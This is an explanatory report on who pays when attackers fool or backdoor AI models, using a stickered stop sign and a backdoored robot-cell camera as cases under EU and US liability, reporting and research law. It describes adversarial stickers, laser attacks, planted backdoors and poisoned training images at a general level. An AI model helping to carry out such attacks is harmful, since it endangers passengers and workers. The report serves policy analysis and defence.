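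The victim can sue the stranger, because anyone who deliberately injures someone owes them compensation. But the police may never find the stranger, and few individuals could pay €800,000.

An injured person can probably get compensation fastest from the taxi company. EU law makes motor insurance compulsory, and some countries, including Germany, hold a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries without proof of fault. The insurer can then try to recover its payment from the carmaker. The town will usually owe money only if it was careless, for example if it left the stickers up for weeks after a resident reported them.

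### Is a model that can be fooled a defective product?

The passenger or the insurer can also claim against the carmaker under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. A manufacturer is liable for damage that its defective product causes, even if it took all reasonable care. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

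The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which would have left products launched that day covered by neither the old directive nor the new one. The European Union corrected the date in May 2026.

Older cars stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Retraining a 2025 car's model to resist a new sticker attack would probably not count as a substantial change.

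A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, whether it can keep learning, and security requirements that affect safety. If a product exists to prevent harm, as the camera in the robot cell does, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. Warnings in the manual can't make a dangerous product safe.

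The passenger will argue that a human driver would have stopped at the stickered sign, and that the public expects a driverless taxi to do the same. The carmaker will reply, as it might to NHTSA in a recall dispute, that every known vision model shares this weakness. The directive doesn't settle this argument, but a court could avoid much of it by considering the whole car rather than the vision model alone. If the car's map showed a stop sign at that junction and the software ignored it, the car is easier to call defective than one with no second source of information.

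A manufacturer also has a defence if even the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This defence will rarely apply to sticker attacks, since Eykholt and colleagues published one on stop signs in 2017. Because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, the lack of a complete remedy is no defence in itself, though it may lower the level of safety that people are entitled to expect.

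If the court finds that the car was defective, the carmaker owes the full €800,000, even though a stranger's crime contributed to the harm. The recitals of the EU directive give almost the same example, of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the court finds no defect, the carmaker owes nothing under the directive. A victim's own carelessness can reduce the sum. A private owner who ignored a security update might lose part of the claim, but this wouldn't apply to a taxi passenger, who has no updates to install.

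The directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but it makes them liable if a product under their control becomes unsafe without one. Suppose researchers publish a new sticker attack in March, the carmaker could have distributed a retrained model by June, and the attack causes a crash in September. The carmaker can't avoid liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory. The directive sets no deadline for an update, so a court would have to decide whether June was realistic.

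Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and not for property they use exclusively for work, so the taxi company gets nothing for its wrecked car. Claims also expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 if an injury is slow to appear. Ordinary updates don't restart this period. If someone planted a backdoor in the model and an attacker first used it in the eleventh year, the people hurt would have no claim under the directive.

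### What the passenger has to prove

The passenger must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Proving a defect in a neural network could require the training records and the results of attack tests, which only the companies have. A passenger with a plausible case can therefore ask the court to order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. If the carmaker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective.

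The court also presumes a defect if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary circumstances. Driving past a stop sign looks like an obvious malfunction, but the carmaker could argue that a sign with stickers on it is not an ordinary circumstance.

If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, or its link to the injury, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The European Union lists machine learning among the reasons a case may be this difficult, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can still try to rebut each presumption.

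These rules would help the passenger most after an attack that leaves no trace, such as one with a laser. The passenger doesn't have to prove there was an attack, only that the car was probably defective and probably caused the injury. A court may also treat a car as defective because another from the same production series has already proved defective, so one successful claim could make later ones much easier.

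### Most countries were late in the summer

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that three countries, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had done so. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

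Delay matters because victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, the passenger would have to rely on the existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. If that isn't enough, the passenger might have to sue the government for the difference.

National laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive is meant to prevent this. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive allows. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden plan less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which the directive might not allow. Business representatives want the Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product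 Liability Directive*.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, an AI liability directive, to deal with claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to prove that a careless provider or user of AI caused the harm, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Product Liability Directive covers manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and sellers, but not a company that merely runs the product. So a passenger who accuses the taxi company of ignoring a warning about stickers has to prove it under ordinary national law.

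Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who wants the law to cover testing and development as well. A car that hits someone during a trial may not yet be on the market, so the Product Liability Directive might not apply. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That is a weak answer for people who are injured, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but doesn't give victims compensation.

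### The same crash in an American court

American courts would decide who pays mainly under state law on negligence and defective products. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises the conclusions of a July 2022 expert workshop organised by Georgetown University's research centre CSET and a Stanford programme. It reports that these doctrines cover AI products, but that almost no case has produced a clear ruling on liability for poor security. Courts often disagree about whether a company owed anyone a duty of care, or they refuse compensation for purely financial losses.

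Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. Owners of Jeeps with the weakness that researchers exposed in 2015 sued the manufacturer, but an appeals court ruled in 2022 that they had not shown such an injury. The taxi passenger's broken bones would meet this requirement.

To prove negligence, the passenger must show that the carmaker failed to take reasonable care. A well-known test, from an American judgment of 1947, treats a precaution as reasonable if its burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by its size L:

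B < P × L.

Suppose it would cost $1 million to make every car in a fleet compare the signs it sees with its map. If this check would prevent two crashes costing $800,000 each over the life of the fleet, the expected saving is $1.6 million, and by this test the carmaker was negligent to leave it out. If it would prevent only one, the carmaker was not negligent. Nobody knows how often such attacks will occur, so experts for the two sides could easily reach opposite results.

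In a claim for defective design, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The passenger would do better to propose the map check as that alternative than a more robust model, because a more robust model would usually be less accurate. Courts in other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the European test.

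The carmaker will also argue that the stranger's crime broke the chain of causation between its design and the injury. An unforeseeable crime can break that chain, but a crime usually doesn't if it is the very danger the company should have guarded against. To argue that the crime was unforeseeable, the carmaker can point out that researchers have documented no confirmed malicious attack of this kind. The passenger can cite a decade of published experiments. The carmaker's own risk assessment would be even stronger evidence if it mentions altered signs.

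American juries can also divide the fault. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault for a fatal 2019 crash on the driver and 33% on Tesla. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction, killing a woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal. Nobody had attacked the car, so the verdict doesn't show how a jury would divide the fault if an attacker had caused the crash.

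Suppose a jury in the sticker case put 60% of the fault on the stranger, 30% on the carmaker and 10% on the town. If each had to pay only its own share and the police never found the stranger, the passenger would collect $320,000 of the $800,000. A European court that considered the car defective would order the carmaker to pay the full amount. The difference is smaller in states that don't let a careless company shift blame onto a criminal it should have guarded against, and punitive damages could make the American award larger than the European one.

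### How contracts move the bill

Under the European directive, the passenger can also claim the full sum from the model supplier if a defect in the model made the car defective. The supplier is not liable if the fault lay in the car's design or the carmaker's instructions. Developers who share open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their model into its product is liable for the model. A company that sells only training pictures may also avoid liability, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In that case, the victim of a poisoned model would have to sue the companies that used the pictures.

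The company that pays can try to recover money from others in the supply chain. Contracts cannot limit the passenger's rights, but companies are largely free to use them to divide the cost among themselves. Reed Smith advises companies to settle who provides security updates and who must hand over the information needed to defend a claim. Widely used open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, disclaim warranties and liability. Commercial suppliers often cap their liability, for example at one year's fees.

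Such a cap can ruin a small company. Suppose the integrator of the robot cell has ten employees and pays €20,000 a year for the camera model. Someone triggers a backdoor in the model, and the arm causes a visitor €800,000 of harm. If the visitor sues the integrator and wins, the integrator can recover only €20,000 from the supplier. It has to find the other €780,000, and its insurance may exclude losses caused by AI.

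If a manufacturer agrees not to seek money from a small software company whose component proves defective, the directive makes that agreement binding. It offers no similar protection to a small integrator that buys from a large supplier and has to accept the supplier's terms. Some national laws help a little. German courts, for example, can strike out unreasonable standard terms even between companies.

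Suppliers have a reasonable case for some limit on their liability. A company that charges €20,000 for a model can't know every machine customers will install it in, and it might refuse to sell to factories if its liability were unlimited. The integrator also controls much of the danger, because it decides whether to fit a light curtain. It is fair to make the integrator pay when a missing curtain causes the injury, but not when the cause is a backdoor it could not have found. A fairer cap for hidden flaws in the model would match the amount of insurance the supplier can buy, which may be far more than a year's fees.

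### Who has to report the attack?

Compensation comes after an injury, while a prompt report could protect later passengers. The EU has several reporting duties, but they are poorly suited to an attack like the stickered sign.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the report | Deadline | Does it cover the taxi crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Among other things, death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No, because cars have their own rules |
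| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a connected product | A vulnerability that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe security incident | First warning within 24 hours | No, for the same reason |
| NIS2 | Operator in a covered sector | A significant incident affecting its service | First warning within 24 hours | Probably not |
| UN Regulation 155 | Carmaker | Results of its security monitoring | At least once a year | Yes |

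EU vehicle law also requires a carmaker to inform the authorities immediately if its vehicles pose a serious risk. But the carmaker may see a single crash at a vandalised sign as bad luck, in which case the authorities hear nothing until the yearly report.

The AI Act's duty to report incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the requirements for those systems start in December 2027. It would then cover the software that closes valves in a gas network. The provider must report an incident once it finds that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, so a provider that blames a faulty valve may never report an attack on its model.

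The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before the Act's main requirements. Germany's bill to implement the Act cleared its parliamentary committee only in October, after the duty had begun, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026). The Act's definitions fit software flaws better than attacks that fool a model. If a thief wears a patterned jacket to evade a factory's camera, the camera's manufacturer may never hear about the theft. If it does, it could argue that the thief exploited no vulnerability, because the software worked as designed.

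The United States took a simpler approach for cars. In 2021, NHTSA began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, whatever the cause, so the reports can include crashes caused by attacks that nobody has recognised.

### Nobody agrees how to list the weaknesses

For ordinary software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives every publicly disclosed flaw a number, so companies can check whether their products contain it. Musser and colleagues found no standard way to track models, datasets and their weaknesses. A weakness may disappear when the provider retrains the model, or exist only in a version that one customer has adapted. People also disagree about what counts as an attack. Someone who wears sunglasses to avoid face recognition deliberately changes the model's input, but few would call this an attack.

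A catalogue entry for the taxi's model that described the exact stickers would cover only one version of one model and show other attackers what to print. A more general warning that stickers can fool the model would be true of nearly every vision model and help nobody. A catalogue would be more useful for backdoors in pre-trained models, because each is a definite fault that many products may share. Most people at the workshop expected existing systems such as CVE to be broad enough for many AI weaknesses, and saw no need for a separate one.

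Participants from industry and government also wanted to share information about attacks regularly, but they had no trusted forum for this. Musser and colleagues warned that the problem would probably go mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had begun to exploit it. They added that companies may lack both the skill to detect attacks on models and the incentive to disclose them.

Reporting has improved somewhat. In October 2024 MITRE, which also maintains the ATLAS catalogue, started a programme for organisations to share anonymised reports of AI incidents. It is voluntary, so it does little about the missing incentive to report. ATLAS describes methods of attack, so a carmaker can't use it to find out whether the model it bought has a particular weakness. The American clearinghouse that opened in July 2026 deals with ordinary software flaws.

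### The risk for people who test

Researchers discovered most of the known weaknesses, sometimes without the manufacturer's permission. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to damage one by sending it code or commands. Musser and colleagues consider it unclear whether this covers attacks that require no break-in, such as those using stickers. The workshop advised against a new law on attacking AI, because such a law might criminalise harmless behaviour and other laws probably already cover malicious attacks.

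Researchers' legal risk depends on how they work. Wang and colleagues tested their stickers on borrowed and rented cars without access to the software, so they probably faced little risk under this law. Someone who sends thousands of queries to a company's online model may break its terms of service and lose their account or be sued. A company can remove much of this risk by publishing a disclosure programme that permits testing and explains how to report the results.

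Security researchers still have only patchy legal protection. Two months before the workshop, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it. In 2024, American copyright officials refused a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI, though an older exemption for security research remains. Portugal went further in 2025 and exempted security researchers from punishment if they meet strict conditions. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a policy for handling vulnerability reports from outsiders.

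Liability law gives companies a reason to discourage research into attacks on their products. Once someone publishes an attack on a particular car, the carmaker can no longer claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness, and an American court is more likely to find the next attack foreseeable. A company that controls who may test its product can delay publication. Legislation should therefore protect researchers whether or not the manufacturer has given them permission.
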